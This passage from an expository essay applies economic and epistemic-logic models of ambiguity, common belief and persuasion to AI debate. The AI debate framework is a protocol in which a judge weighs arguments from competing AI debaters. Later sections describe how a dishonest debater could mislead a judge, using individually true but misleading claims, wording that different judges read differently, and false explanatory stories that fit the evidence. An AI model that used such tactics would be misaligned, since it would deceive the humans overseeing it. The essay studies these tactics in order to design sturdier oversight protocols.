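| ω₃ | 405 | Scarlet | Burgundy | False |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two players' labels at 400, but the table follows from the boundaries.

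Suppose the wavelength is 403, so both players see a burgundy car. Player 1 can rule out 405, because the car would then look scarlet to them. That leaves 400 and 403, and *q* is true in both, so player 1 gives *q* a probability of 1. Player 2 can rule out 400 but not 405, and gives *q* a probability of 1/2.

Both players know exactly what the proposition *q* means, and a measurement would settle it. They disagree about *q* because they learned about the wavelength through an ambiguous word, "burgundy". *q* is player 1's definition of "burgundy", so player 1 learns from the word whether *q* is true, while player 2 learns much less about it.

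The example also works outside colour. Halpern and Kets suggest replacing the nanometres with thousands of new jobs and "burgundy" with "burgeoning". On hearing that the economy is burgeoning, one player would conclude that it has added at most 403,000 jobs, and the other that it has added at least 403,000.

AI models draw colour boundaries in different places too. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 plain colour samples to several small models and asked them to name each sample 100 times. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". So "blue" from GLM4.1V rules out fewer colours than "blue" from Qwen2.5. The models mostly matched people on typical colours and did worse on in-between shades. Molmo 7B, for example, agreed with human names on 98% of typical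 samples, but agreed with a computational model of human naming on only about 82% of a fuller set.

### Common, shared and public signals

The two players at the car received the same signal, but neither could be sure that the other had. Perhaps this uncertainty explains their disagreement, and the ambiguity has little to do with it. To find out, Halpern and Kets distinguish three kinds of signal:

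| Signal | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Everyone receives σ | σ₁ = σ₂ = σ |
| Shared | Everyone receives σ and believes that everyone has received it | EB(rec₁(σ) ∧ rec₂(σ)) |
| Public | Everyone receives σ, and it is common belief that everyone has received it | CB(rec₁(σ) ∧ rec₂(σ)) |

Here, believing something means giving it a probability of 1. EB stands for "everyone believes". CB stands for common belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Williams, in *Publicity and commitment to believe*, describes common belief as the standard philosophical analysis of public information.

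In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney to say she will be in town tomorrow, either in separate messages or in one message to both. Either way, both men know she is coming, but if she writes separately, neither knows that the other knows.

When people receive separate emails, their beliefs can differ even if no word is ambiguous. Halpern and Kets show this with a three-state example in the 2012 version of their work. Applied to Betty's emails, their example has three equally likely states: both messages arrive, only Fred's arrives, or only Barney's arrives. If both arrive, Fred is certain that his message arrived, but Barney gives this a probability of only 1/2. Although they received a common signal and read its words in the same way, the signal isn't shared.

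After seeing the car, each player thinks there is a 1/2 probability that the other saw a different colour. The sight of the car isn't a shared signal either, at least if "player 2 saw a burgundy car" means that player 2 saw a car that player 2 would call burgundy.

### When a shared signal is enough

If the players have a common interpretation, a shared signal leaves them with identical posteriors. Let S₁ be the set of states in which player 1 receives σ, and S₂ the set in which player 2 does. When player 1 receives σ, they are certain that player 2 did too, so the part of S₁ outside S₂ has probability zero. By the same argument, the part of S₂ outside S₁ has probability zero. Since the two sets differ only by states of probability zero, updating the same prior on either one gives the same posterior.

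Halpern and Kets also prove that without ambiguity, every shared signal is public. This is surprising, because everyone believing something usually falls far short of common belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who all arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think nobody else knows, until one of them says it aloud.

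A shared signal is different because it includes a belief about who received it, and because the players have no other information. If receiving σ makes player 1 certain that both players received it, it does so in every state in which player 1 receives σ. Player 2 is certain that player 1 received σ, so player 2 is also certain that player 1 is certain that both received it. The same reasoning applies at every further level.

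### A shared signal that divides two people

With ambiguity, a shared signal no longer guarantees the same beliefs. The counterexample in the 2015 paper has two equally likely states, ω and ω′, and the players read "received σ" differently:

- For player 1, "player 1 received σ" and "player 2 received σ" are both true only in ω.
- For player 2, both sentences are true in ω and in ω′.

Suppose the actual state is ω. Both players believe that they both received σ, so the signal is shared. But player 1 is now certain of ω, while player 2 still gives it a probability of 1/2.

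The car example illustrates this if we drop the 400-nanometre state. At 403, both players call the car burgundy, and at 405 only player 2 does. Each player takes "the other one saw a burgundy car" to mean that the other saw a car that is burgundy by the speaker's own standard. At 403, both players see burgundy and are certain that the other did too, because they were looking at the same car. But player 1 knows that the wavelength is 403, while player 2 can't rule out 405.

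The earlier proof requires player 2 to be certain that the actual state is one in which player 1 would say "I received σ." It fails because player 2 is certain only that player 1 received σ in player 2's sense of the words.

A public signal closes this gap. It makes player 2 certain that player 1 *believes* they both received σ, and a sentence about player 1's beliefs uses player 1's reading. So player 2 assigns probability 1 to the states in which player 1 has updated. Player 1 does the same for player 2, and the rest of the proof works as before. In the counterexample, player 2 can't be certain of player 1's belief, because in ω′ player 1 would believe that neither of them had received σ.

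Halpern and Kets also state the converse, that if a common signal leaves everyone with identical posteriors, it is public. With ambiguity, this seems to require that the signal also be shared. Otherwise two players could agree about every state while one of them, using words oddly, denied that the other had received anything. A shared signal is public exactly when it leaves everyone with the same beliefs.

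Although common belief has infinitely many levels, the proof in Halpern and Kets's model needs only the second. Once everyone believes that everyone believes they all received σ, their posteriors are identical and the remaining levels follow, so checking common belief doesn't require checking every level. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss cases in which a fact seems obviously public but can't be common knowledge at every level, and they prefer a definition that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis.

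### What a transcript makes public

Halpern and Kets don't discuss AI, but a debate has the features of their model. The judge and both debaters see the same transcript, and each knows that the others see it. This doesn't guarantee common belief in its claims, because they may interpret the same words differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's evening gown and says, "It was my fault." The guest already knew whose fault it was, but now she also knows that the waiter knows. This works only if the guest understands the remark as the waiter meant it, rather than just seeing or hearing the same words, and the waiter can count on her doing so.

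Suppose Bob says that a new passport takes two weeks. The judge thinks this includes time in the post, and Alice thinks it doesn't. Both are certain that everyone in the debate has received Bob's claim. But the judge now expects a traveller whose flight leaves in sixteen days to catch it, while Alice is still unsure whether the passport will arrive in time.

Everyone can see Bob's sentence on the screen, so its appearance is a public signal. If everyone agreed on the circumstances in which Bob would write it, they would all learn the same thing from it. But a reader who trusts Bob expects him to write the sentence when it is true as that reader interprets it, so readers who interpret it differently can learn different things. Halpern and Kets handle this case by letting the players' priors differ.

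In a real debate, Alice may also have looked up the delivery times, and then her beliefs would differ from the judge's whatever Bob wrote. The model is more useful for the narrower question of whether the judge has understood from a claim what a debater thinks they have. Since the second level is enough, a protocol could test this by asking the judge what the claim means and whether the debater would agree with that reading. Experiments tend not to record this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, which shows how far their beliefs moved but not what they took the claims to mean.

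Words for probability are a likely source of misunderstanding because debaters and judges need them so often. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to give each of eleven such expressions a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. So if an AI debater writes that a late passport is "possible", a human judge may well think the risk is smaller than the debater meant.

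The human average comes from a synthesis of 20 older studies, and it averages together people who put "possible" near zero and people who put it near 50%. Two human judges could therefore disagree about the word by more than the average person disagrees with the average model.

As in the debate proofs, though, a debater can usually manage without sharing the judge's reading of a word if she can predict it. Suppose Alice knows that the wavelength is 403 and wants to convince a judge of *q*, and the judge reads "burgundy" as player 2 does. If she knows the judge's boundaries, she can predict that "the car is burgundy" will bring the judge's probability for *q* only to 1/2, and give the wavelength instead.

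People can disagree about a sentence even after receiving the same public signal. Halpern and Kets point out in the 2012 version that people who understand each other's readings can agree on the probability of every state and still disagree on the probability of a sentence. If a public measurement shows that the wavelength is either 403 or 405, both players give each value a probability of 1/2. Player 1 then thinks it 50% likely that the car is burgundy, while player 2 is certain that it is. In a debate about whether the car is burgundy, these two could agree on all the evidence and still give different verdicts.

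### Truthful signals and players who understand each other

In the model, every signal is true as its recipient reads it, and nobody chooses signals to influence anyone. The disagreements above therefore arise without lies or deliberately misleading wording. Debaters, however, choose their words to win, and the model doesn't predict which words they would choose.

*Coordination through ambiguous language* (Crescenzi, 2022) adds players who have to act on what they hear, though the signals are still truthful. The players agree in advance on a list of instructions, such as "if the temperature is extreme, meet indoors". In Crescenzi's example, Ann and Bob have different limits for "extreme". With made-up numbers, Ann might mean 0°C or below and 30°C or above, while Bob means 5°C or below and 35°C or above. At 30°C, Ann goes indoors and Bob waits outside.

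At 0°C Ann and Bob both go indoors, but neither can be sure of meeting the other. If the four temperatures in the example (0, 5, 17.5 and 30°C) are equally likely, Ann thinks 30°C is as likely as 0°C, and at 30°C Bob would stay outside. Bob thinks 5°C is as likely as 0°C, and at 5°C Ann would stay outside.

Crescenzi proves that players can settle on a plan that none of them wants to abandon, but they may hold different beliefs about what the others will do. The rules of a debate can also leave people with different beliefs, since everyone can accept "the most useful true thing" as the standard but expect different verdicts from it.

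The model also assumes that each player has a fixed reading of every sentence. This assumption fits some language models better than others. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, and then separately asked what number that expression stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Llama 3 8B's was off by almost 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

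The least realistic assumption is probably that the players understand each other's readings. In an experiment reported in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 1,799 people answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Participants expected far more agreement than that. The results suggest that people overestimate how well others share their concepts, although judging similarity isn't the same as deciding whether a sentence is true.

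*A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) also models people who, like the voters listening to an ambiguous politician, think their own reading is the only one.

The two people at the car can learn more by talking if they know each other's boundaries for "burgundy." Suppose the wavelength is 403 and each says, "I see burgundy." With that knowledge, player 1 can rule out 400 and player 2 can rule out 405, so both become certain that it is 403. If each instead assumes that the other uses the word as they do, neither learns anything from the other's remark, and player 2 still gives *q* a probability of 1/2.

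## Common interpretation or common prior

The two people looking at the burgundy car start from the same probabilities and end up with different ones. Aumann (1976) proved a limit on such disagreements in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is like common belief, except that people can only know what is true. Halpern and Kets note that the theorem also holds for common belief, as long as the disagreement is about probabilities or expected values. So people with a common prior can't have common belief that their probabilities differ.

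### Why open disagreement can't last

It isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, pictured here as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws card 1 and tells player 1 only that it is 1 or 2, and player 2 only that it is not 4. Both players are then asked for the probability that the card is 1 or 4.

Player 1 knows that the card is 1 or 2, and answers 1/2. Player 2 knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and answers 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer. But player 2 can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, player 1 couldn't rule out the 4 and so wouldn't know player 2's answer. The two probabilities are therefore not common belief.

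If the players now announce their answers in turn, the difference disappears. When player 2 says "1/3", everyone learns that the card isn't the 4. If the card were a 3, player 1 would then change their answer to 0. Player 1 still says "1/2", so player 2 can rule out the 3 and changes their answer to 1/2 as well.

The proof works the same way for any event A. Let P be the set of states that the players can't rule out, or think that someone might be unable to rule out, and so on. If it is common belief that player 1 gives A a probability of q₁, player 1 must give that answer throughout P. A then has a share q₁ of each of player 1's information sets in P, and so of P as a whole:

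μ(A ∩ P) = q₁ μ(P)

The same argument for player 2 gives μ(A ∩ P) = q₂ μ(P). Both use the same prior μ, so q₁ = q₂.

The car example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the players' probabilities aren't common belief. If the players know each other's boundaries for "burgundy" and announce those probabilities, each learns as much as if the other had said which colour they see, and both become certain of the wavelength.

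### Disagreement when there is nothing left to learn

Announcing probabilities helped because both players understood the question about the wavelength in the same way, but it doesn't help if they interpret the question differently. Halpern and Kets show this with a one-state model in which a sentence *p* is true for player 1 and false for player 2. The players have a common prior because both give the only state a probability of 1, and neither player could be missing any information.

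The iceberg debate fits this model if both debaters know every relevant volume. Let *p* be "the iceberg's displacement increases." A debater who takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone is certain that *p* is true, and one who takes it to mean the ice and air together is certain that *p* is false.

Aumann's theorem still holds in this case because it is about sets of states, not sentences. But a judge in an AI debate has to rule on sentences.

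The players' beliefs about their disagreement depend on whether they realise that the sentence *p* has two readings, and Halpern and Kets model both cases. Under innermost scope, a player knows that others may read *p* differently, and uses another player's reading to work out whether that player believes *p*. Under outermost scope, this possibility doesn't occur to the player, who applies their own reading to everyone's beliefs.

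| | Player 1 takes it to be common belief that | Player 2 takes it to be common belief that |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost scope | Player 1 believes *p* and player 2 believes not-*p* | Player 1 believes *p* and player 2 believes not-*p* |
| Outermost scope | *p* is true | *p* is false |

Under innermost scope, the players agree to disagree. Under outermost scope, each thinks there is no disagreement, and Halpern and Kets remark that this seems to model "a rather common situation."

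Players who know about the second reading can predict each other's answers without sharing a reading, but players who don't know about it can neither predict each other's answers nor agree on a reading. If one of them says that the displacement stays the same, the other will probably think this is a mistake or a lie. In their 2014 work on the logic of ambiguity, Halpern and Kets suggest that a listener might start to wonder whether the speaker means something else if the description, as the listener reads it, would be true in no possible state. A debater can't count on this, since most ambiguous claims make sense on the wrong reading.

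### How far apart commonly believed probabilities can be

In the one-state example, the readings differ with probability 1. Most sentences are less ambiguous than that, and Halpern and Kets prove that the possible disagreement shrinks with the ambiguity. They call a sentence φ only ε-ambiguous if the states in which the players disagree about its truth have a total prior probability of at most ε. Suppose that the players have a common prior and know about each other's readings, and that b′ is greater than b + ε. Then the following can't be true:

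CB(prᵢ(φ) < b and prⱼ(φ) > b′)

Here prᵢ(φ) is the probability that player *i* gives to φ, and CB again stands for common belief. (The printed formula has player *i* in both places, but the proof shows that the second should be player *j*.)

Suppose Bob claims that "a new passport takes at most two weeks". He counts only the processing time, while the judge adds the time in the post. Ten combinations of processing and postal times are equally likely. The sentence is true on both readings in seven of them and false on both in two. In the tenth, processing takes thirteen days and the post takes three, so the sentence is true for Bob and false for the judge, which makes ε = 0.1.

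If they know each other's readings and have no other information, it is common belief that Bob gives the sentence a probability of 80% and the judge gives it 70%. It can't be common belief that their probabilities differ by more than ten points, for example that the judge's is below 60% and Bob's is above 70%.

The proof extends Aumann's. If it is common belief that the judge's probability is below 60%, the sentence as the judge reads it must have a prior probability below 60%. By the same argument, the sentence as Bob reads it must have a prior probability above 70%. The two readings would then have to differ on states with a total probability of more than 10%.

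This bound holds only if every state is reachable, meaning that a chain of "someone might think that someone might think" connects it to the actual state. This condition matters for debate because public evidence can break it. If a published record rules out the seven cases in which the sentence is clearly true, three equally likely cases remain, and Bob gives the sentence a probability of 1/3 while the judge gives it zero. If the record also rules out the two cases in which the sentence is clearly false, Bob is certain that it is true and the judge is certain that it is false.

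More generally, when public evidence leaves only cases with a total prior probability of *r*, the bound can rise to ε/*r*. This follows from applying the theorem to the remaining cases, though Halpern and Kets don't discuss it. Debaters have little reason to spend time on cases that are clear to everyone, so a debate may well raise the bound. A phrase that causes no trouble in nine cases out of ten can still leave the judge and a debater in complete disagreement about the one case they discuss.

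### Rewriting ambiguity as different priors

Economists usually explain lasting disagreement by giving people different priors. Halpern and Kets ask whether this is just another way of describing ambiguity. They treat two models as equivalent if the same sentences, including sentences about beliefs, hold throughout both. They find that every model with ambiguity and a common prior has an equivalent model with a common interpretation and different priors, but some models with different priors have no equivalent with ambiguity and a common prior.

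For players who know about each other's readings, the construction makes a separate copy of all the states for each player. In player 1's copy, everyone reads each sentence as player 1 did, and in player 2's copy, everyone reads it as player 2 did. Each player then puts all their prior probability on their own copy. The single state of the iceberg example becomes two:

| State | "The iceberg's displacement increases" | Player 1's prior | Player 2's prior |
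|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | True for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | False for everyone | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 still believes the sentence and player 2 doesn't, and this is still common belief. But the players no longer have a common prior, since each is certain of a state that the other thinks impossible. The rewriting is also rather artificial, because the iceberg contains the same volumes of ice and air in both copies, so no measurement could show which player is right.

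We don't need copies for players who are unaware of the ambiguity. To describe the world as player 1 sees it, we can give everyone player 1's reading and keep the common prior. Aumann's theorem then holds in the world as each of these players sees it. If such a player runs into an open disagreement, they will have to attribute it to something other than the wording.

For the other direction, Halpern and Kets give a counterexample with three players and a single sentence *p*, such as "the passport is ready." All three players read *p* the same way. Player 1, a clerk at the passport office, knows whether *p* is true. Players 2 and 3 have no information, and player 2 gives *p* a probability of 2/3 while player 3 gives it 3/4.

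A common prior with different readings of *p* could not produce the same beliefs. Players 2 and 3 are both certain that *p* is true exactly when the clerk believes *p*. "The clerk believes *p*" always uses the clerk's reading, so it picks out the same set of states, E, for everyone. But player 2's figure would require the common prior to give E a probability of 2/3, and player 3's would require 3/4.

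Halpern and Kets add that in every model equivalent to this one, whatever its priors, all the players must read *p* the same way. This is because everyone accepts the clerk's belief as the test of whether *p* is true.

Halpern and Kets see the fact that different priors can describe more situations as a reason to prefer ambiguity. Ambiguity gives a reason for people's beliefs to differ, and that reason limits how they can differ. They cite the economist Stephen Morris, who argued in 1995 that modellers should assume different priors only when they can imagine where the differences came from. Mailath and Samuelson make a similar complaint in *Learning under Diverse World Views* (2019), that models with different priors put almost no limits on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. A researcher who can choose each person's prior freely can explain nearly any pattern of disagreement,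 and so learns little from explaining it.

In their 2014 work, Halpern and Kets also remove ambiguity without changing the priors. They attach a reader to each basic sentence, so that *p* becomes "*p* as player 1 reads it" or "*p* as player 2 reads it." Everyone reads these longer sentences the same way, and the states, information and probabilities stay the same. In the iceberg debate, both sides would agree that the displacement of the ice increases and that the combined displacement of the ice and air does not.

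They still think modeling ambiguity directly is useful, because it describes the situation as the players see it. Someone who doesn't know that there is a second reading won't add the label. But the model gives each player a fixed reading, so a different model would be needed for a judge who hesitates between two meanings of "displacement".

### A public announcement that both sides believe

The copies in the iceberg example exist only to make the mathematics work. In the 2015 paper, Halpern and Kets give a more natural example in which an ambiguous public text leads to different priors. A central bank will announce whether the economy is burgeoning. The economy has added 400,000, 403,000 or 405,000 jobs, and both players think these figures are equally likely. Player 1 would call the economy burgeoning at 400,000 or 403,000, and player 2 would do so at 403,000 or 405,000.

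Both believe that the bank will tell the truth, and each takes this to mean the truth as they themselves read the word. They therefore expect different announcements:

| Jobs added | Announcement | Player 1's prior | Player 2's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | "Burgeoning" | 1/3 | 0 |
| 400,000 | "Not burgeoning" | 0 | 1/3 |
| 403,000 | "Burgeoning" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 405,000 | "Burgeoning" | 0 | 1/3 |
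| 405,000 | "Not burgeoning" | 1/3 | 0 |

The players agree about the jobs, and disagree only about what the bank would say in two of the three cases.

Once the bank says "burgeoning", the players also disagree about how many jobs the economy added. Player 1 is certain that it added fewer than 404,000, while player 2 thinks this is only 50% likely. They could bet on it. If player 2 sells player 1 a ticket for 75 cents that pays a dollar if the figure is below 404,000, each expects to gain 25 cents.

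With a common prior, people would not make a bet like this. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which examines the common-prior assumption, describes the standard result that once people's wish to trade is common knowledge, they expect the same value from the asset. The paper also lists other possible reasons why real markets are so busy, including errors in sending and receiving information. Ambiguity is another possible reason, and Halpern and Kets point out that in this case it leads to trade without any private information.

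Unlike the people at the car, these players won't come to agree by announcing their probabilities. Each can already predict the other's probability from the earlier announcement, so they learn nothing about the jobs from hearing it.

But they could ask the bank what it means by "burgeoning." Their priors differ over a matter of fact: what the bank would have announced if the figure had been 400,000 or 405,000. Likewise, if the judge and Alice draw different conclusions from Bob's sentence about passports in a debate transcript, they disagree about the circumstances under which Bob would have written it. A saved copy of Bob can provide evidence on that question, so cross-examination may settle a disagreement that looks like a difference in priors.

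### Objections to the common prior

All of this treats a common prior as the normal case, but Aumann had doubts about that from the start. He writes in the 1976 paper that the theorem might be evidence against common priors, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He doesn't consider this conclusive, since people may respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic biases.

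Others argue that people probably don't have a common prior. If they did, they could never publicly disagree about anything, even if they had different information, yet people who seem rational do so all the time. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asks why economists treat tastes and probabilities so differently. In the standard theory of choice, due to Leonard Savage, each person has their own utilities and probabilities. Economists readily accept that two people may value the same thing differently, but usually build their models as if both had started with the same beliefs.

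Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* answers the argument from public disagreement. Aumann's proof assumes more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior people share, that they all update on it in the standard way, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman gives examples in which relaxing just one of these assumptions lets people with a common prior agree to disagree, even though none of them makes a mistake. Two jurors who still disagree after a long trial may therefore have the same prior without knowing it.

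There are also positive arguments for common priors. Hanson (2006) argues that ideal reasoners who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same ones. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, describe the more usual defence, that enough shared experience will remove any disagreement people start with. Even if this is right, it helps little in a single debate, where a judge may spend ten minutes reading.

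Two debaters that are copies of the same model are probably closer to having a common prior than any two people, because they start with identical weights. We have no similar reason to expect a human judge to share their prior. So the objections to the common prior make Aumann's theorem a weaker guide to what judges will do, but they don't make ambiguity less important, because a judge can have both an unusual prior and an unusual reading.

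### What a surprising verdict could mean

None of these works covers how a debater should respond to an unexpected verdict, so the following is an inference from the models. Suppose Bob tells the judge that "expedited service takes two weeks", meaning that the two weeks include time in the post. He expects the judge to give Bali 80%, but the judge gives it 30%.

The judge may understand Bob's claim but think that passport offices usually miss their deadlines. This is a difference in priors, and Bob should offer evidence, such as figures for how many passports arrive late. Or the judge may think that the two weeks don't include time in the post, in which case Bob should restate the claim as "the passport will reach the traveller within fourteen days of posting the form."

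Each remedy barely helps with the other problem. If Bob quoted five more sources that say "two weeks", a judge who leaves out time in the post would misread all five. A more exact statement of the deadline won't reassure a judge who distrusts passport offices. That judge may be right, in which case Bob should change his mind.

Bob can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge misread him or has a different prior, because both can produce exactly the same probabilities. He can learn more by restating the claim and asking again. If the judge's probability rises from 30% to 80%, the problem was probably the wording. If it stays at 30%, the more likely cause is the judge's prior, or something the judge knows that Bob doesn't.

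Another test, suggested by the example of the clerk, is to have both sides agree in advance on what would settle the matter, such as the date on a delivery receipt. If they accept that "the passport arrives in time" is true exactly when the receipt is dated before the flight, and still give it probabilities of 80% and 30%, they aren't disagreeing about what that sentence means. They may still have interpreted an earlier piece of evidence differently, as the two players did with the central bank's announcement.

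The size of the gap between Bob and the judge can also be informative. If two readings of a sentence differ in only a tenth of the cases still open, the choice of reading can explain at most ten of the gap's fifty points.

A debater trained on many verdicts might find the cause of a surprising verdict without asking the judge, by comparing debates on different subjects. If the judge distrusts passport offices, Bob will be surprised whenever passports come up, however he words his claims. A judge who doesn't count time in the post will also surprise him in a debate about how long a laptop repair takes.

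## Rival interpretations of evidence that nobody disputes

In the passport example, Bob wanted the judge to understand him. A debater who has to defend a wrong answer may prefer the judge to misunderstand. Barnes and colleagues found that such a debater can mislead the judge with claims that are individually true.

In the iceberg debate, for example, the dishonest debater could say that the iceberg sits lower once the air escapes, that more ice is then under water, and that a floating object raises the water level if it takes up more room below the surface. All three claims are true, and the judge makes the mistake by concluding from them that the water spills over. Unlike the argument with X1 and X2, this one doesn't need any word to change its meaning. The honest debater has to pick one claim to challenge, and will lose on any of them.

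### A debate about what the claims support

The OpenAI team's solution was to add to every round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The debaters can debate this question in the next round, which the team called a meta-debate. The honest debater can then accept all the claims about the iceberg and explain that the extra ice only fills the space the air used to take up.

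But "given" has two reasonable readings. It could mean that the judge should use only the claims from that round. If the honest debater didn't mention the air in its claims, it can't do so now, and the judge may think "the water spills over" has more support. Or it could mean that the judge should treat those claims as settled while the debaters add others. The honest debater can then explain about the air, but its opponent can add more claims that are true and misleading, and the meta-debate may turn back into the original debate.

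A dishonest debater could even use both readings, the first to exclude the explanation about the air and the second to introduce something new. The rules should therefore specify which reading applies. The second is probably better, since a misleading argument usually works by leaving something out. The rule-makers would have to decide this only once, because the wording is the same in every round.

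The debaters would still disagree about what the agreed facts show, and the judge would need a way to choose between their interpretations.

### The interpretation that fits best

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a listener who already has the facts and picks whichever interpretation explains them best. An interpretation, which they call a model, gives the probability of the observed data in each state the world might be in. The listener has a default interpretation *d*, and switches to a persuader's interpretation *m* if it makes the data at least as likely:

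Σ m(h | ω) μ₀(ω) ≥ Σ d(h | ω) μ₀(ω)

Here *h* is the data and μ₀(ω) is the listener's prior for state ω. Each side of the formula is the overall probability of the data under one interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call that interpretation's fit.

In their main example, an investor looks at an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By default, the investor also assumes that the same rate applied to all five startups, which is true in this example. Under these assumptions, the investor estimates a 57% chance that the sixth startup will succeed, and the probability of exactly this record is 1/60, or 1.7%.

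A persuader who wants the investor to put money in says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the estimate to 80%. The story also fits the record better. Under it, the probability of two failures in a row is 1/3 and that of three successes in a row is 1/4, so the whole record has a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. That is five times the record's probability under the true story, and the investor accepts the false one.

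The persuader had the advantage of seeing the record before deciding where to put the change. Putting it anywhere else would have given a worse fit and a lower estimate.

The need to fit the data limits what a persuader can achieve. Suppose Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and sees that one fund had high returns last year. By default, Pat assumes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have such a year. High returns then have a probability of 35%, and seeing them raises Pat's estimate of the chance that this fund is good to 43%. Pat will invest only if that estimate reaches 50%.

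A broker might say that all good funds have high returns and no bad ones do. High returns would then have a probability of only 20%, so the story fits worse than Pat's default, and Pat rejects it. But if the broker says that all good funds and 19% of bad ones have high returns, the story fits slightly better than the default. Pat then puts the chance that the fund is good at 57% and invests. If Pat had initially thought that only 10% of funds are good, no story could have both fitted well enough and persuaded Pat to invest.

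Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. If an interpretation makes some state *k* times as probable as it was before, the data have a probability of at most 1/*k* under that interpretation. An interpretation that fits the data well therefore can't change the listener's mind much.

### Telling the truth and competing with it

In AI debate, an opponent is there to object. How much this helps depends on what the opponent wants and is willing to say:

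| Who interprets the entrepreneur's record | Investor's estimate for the sixth startup |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so the investor keeps the true default | 57% |
| A persuader who may say only that something changed | 80% |
| A persuader who may say anything, against someone who tells the truth | Up to 99% |
| The same persuader, against someone who wants the investor to hold correct beliefs and may use a false story to achieve this | Up to 76% |
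| Two persuaders who want opposite estimates and may say anything | 50% |

To reach 99%, the persuader claims that this exact record is certain for the best sixtieth of entrepreneurs and impossible for everyone else. This claim is absurd, but it gives the record a probability of 1/60, the same as the true explanation does, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener sides with the persuader in a tie. Real judges would probably reject the claim because, unlike the listener in the main version of the model, they have some sense of which explanations are plausible.

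The opponent can do better with a false story that leads to the right beliefs. One such story gives the record a probability of about 48%, which is 29 times the true figure, and the persuader has to match that. But an honest debater can't use this defence, because it makes only claims it believes. When the truth involves a lot of chance, the honest debater has to admit that the evidence could easily have turned out differently, while its opponent can offer a story in which nothing happened by chance.

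With two opposed persuaders, the investor ends up back at 50%, the estimate they had before seeing the record. Either persuader can say that the record would have been the same however good the entrepreneur was. No story fits the data better, because this one makes them inevitable, and an investor who accepts it learns nothing from them. Whenever the estimate moves away from 50%, the persuader who wants it to move back can use this story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when the listener will consider any interpretation, no other outcome is stable.

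Irving and colleagues hoped that competition would favour the truth. Some economic models support a similar hope when persuaders choose which facts to reveal, since each side has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example of a trial, by contrast, the two sides compete over interpretation, and the jurors reach the verdict they would have reached without any of the evidence that was open to interpretation. Collecting more such evidence doesn't help. Likewise, a judge in an AI debate who initially leaned towards the wrong answer would end up choosing it.

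This result is probably too pessimistic for many debates. It doesn't cover evidence that everyone interprets the same way, which is nearly all the evidence in a debate about arithmetic. Debaters can also dispute an interpretation directly. If the broker says that 19% of bad funds had high returns, an opponent can make that claim the subject of the next round, and someone can count the funds. It would be much harder to check whether one entrepreneur's record was inevitable.

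More evidence may not help an honest debater. Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, finds that disclosing everything can backfire when a well-meaning source provides the data and a self-interested narrator offers a misleading interpretation of it. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, data with only one accepted interpretation make the listener harder to mislead, while data open to many interpretations make the listener easier to mislead. An honest debater may therefore do better with one clear measurement than with twenty studies that the opponent can explain away.

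The order of speaking can matter too. If jurors absorb the prosecutor's story before the defence begins, the defence may be unable to win them back. This is another reason to have both debaters present their arguments at the same time, as the OpenAI team did.

### One story for several judges

A persuader has a harder task when several people hear the same story. Suppose the broker also wants to persuade Oscar, who thinks that 40% of funds are good. By default, Oscar believes that 64% of funds had high returns last year, whether good or bad. For the broker's story to fit at least that well, it has to be that all good funds and at least 40% of bad ones had high returns. Oscar then gives the fund a 62.5% chance of being good and invests. But the same story raises Pat's estimate only to 38%, and the story that worked on Pat doesn't fit well enough for Oscar to accept it.

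Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that persuaders do better when they can send each listener a private message. This suggests that a panel of judges with different priors who all read the same transcript would be harder to mislead than a single judge.

However, their argument assumes that Pat and Oscar understand the story in the same way. Suppose the broker says, "Good funds had high returns last year, and most bad ones didn't." If Pat takes "most" to mean about 81% and Oscar takes it to mean 60%, each hears the version that persuades them, and both invest. The broker has in effect sent each of them a different private message using the same sentence. So a panel offers less protection when a debater can predict how each judge will read an ambiguous word.

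### Explaining only the good news

The broker's figures were false, but an interpreter can also mislead by accurately explaining only some of the evidence. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) gives the example of an employee who wants to know whether a promotion is likely. The general manager talks to the employee, and a human resources manager then explains what some of the general manager's words or gestures have meant in the past.

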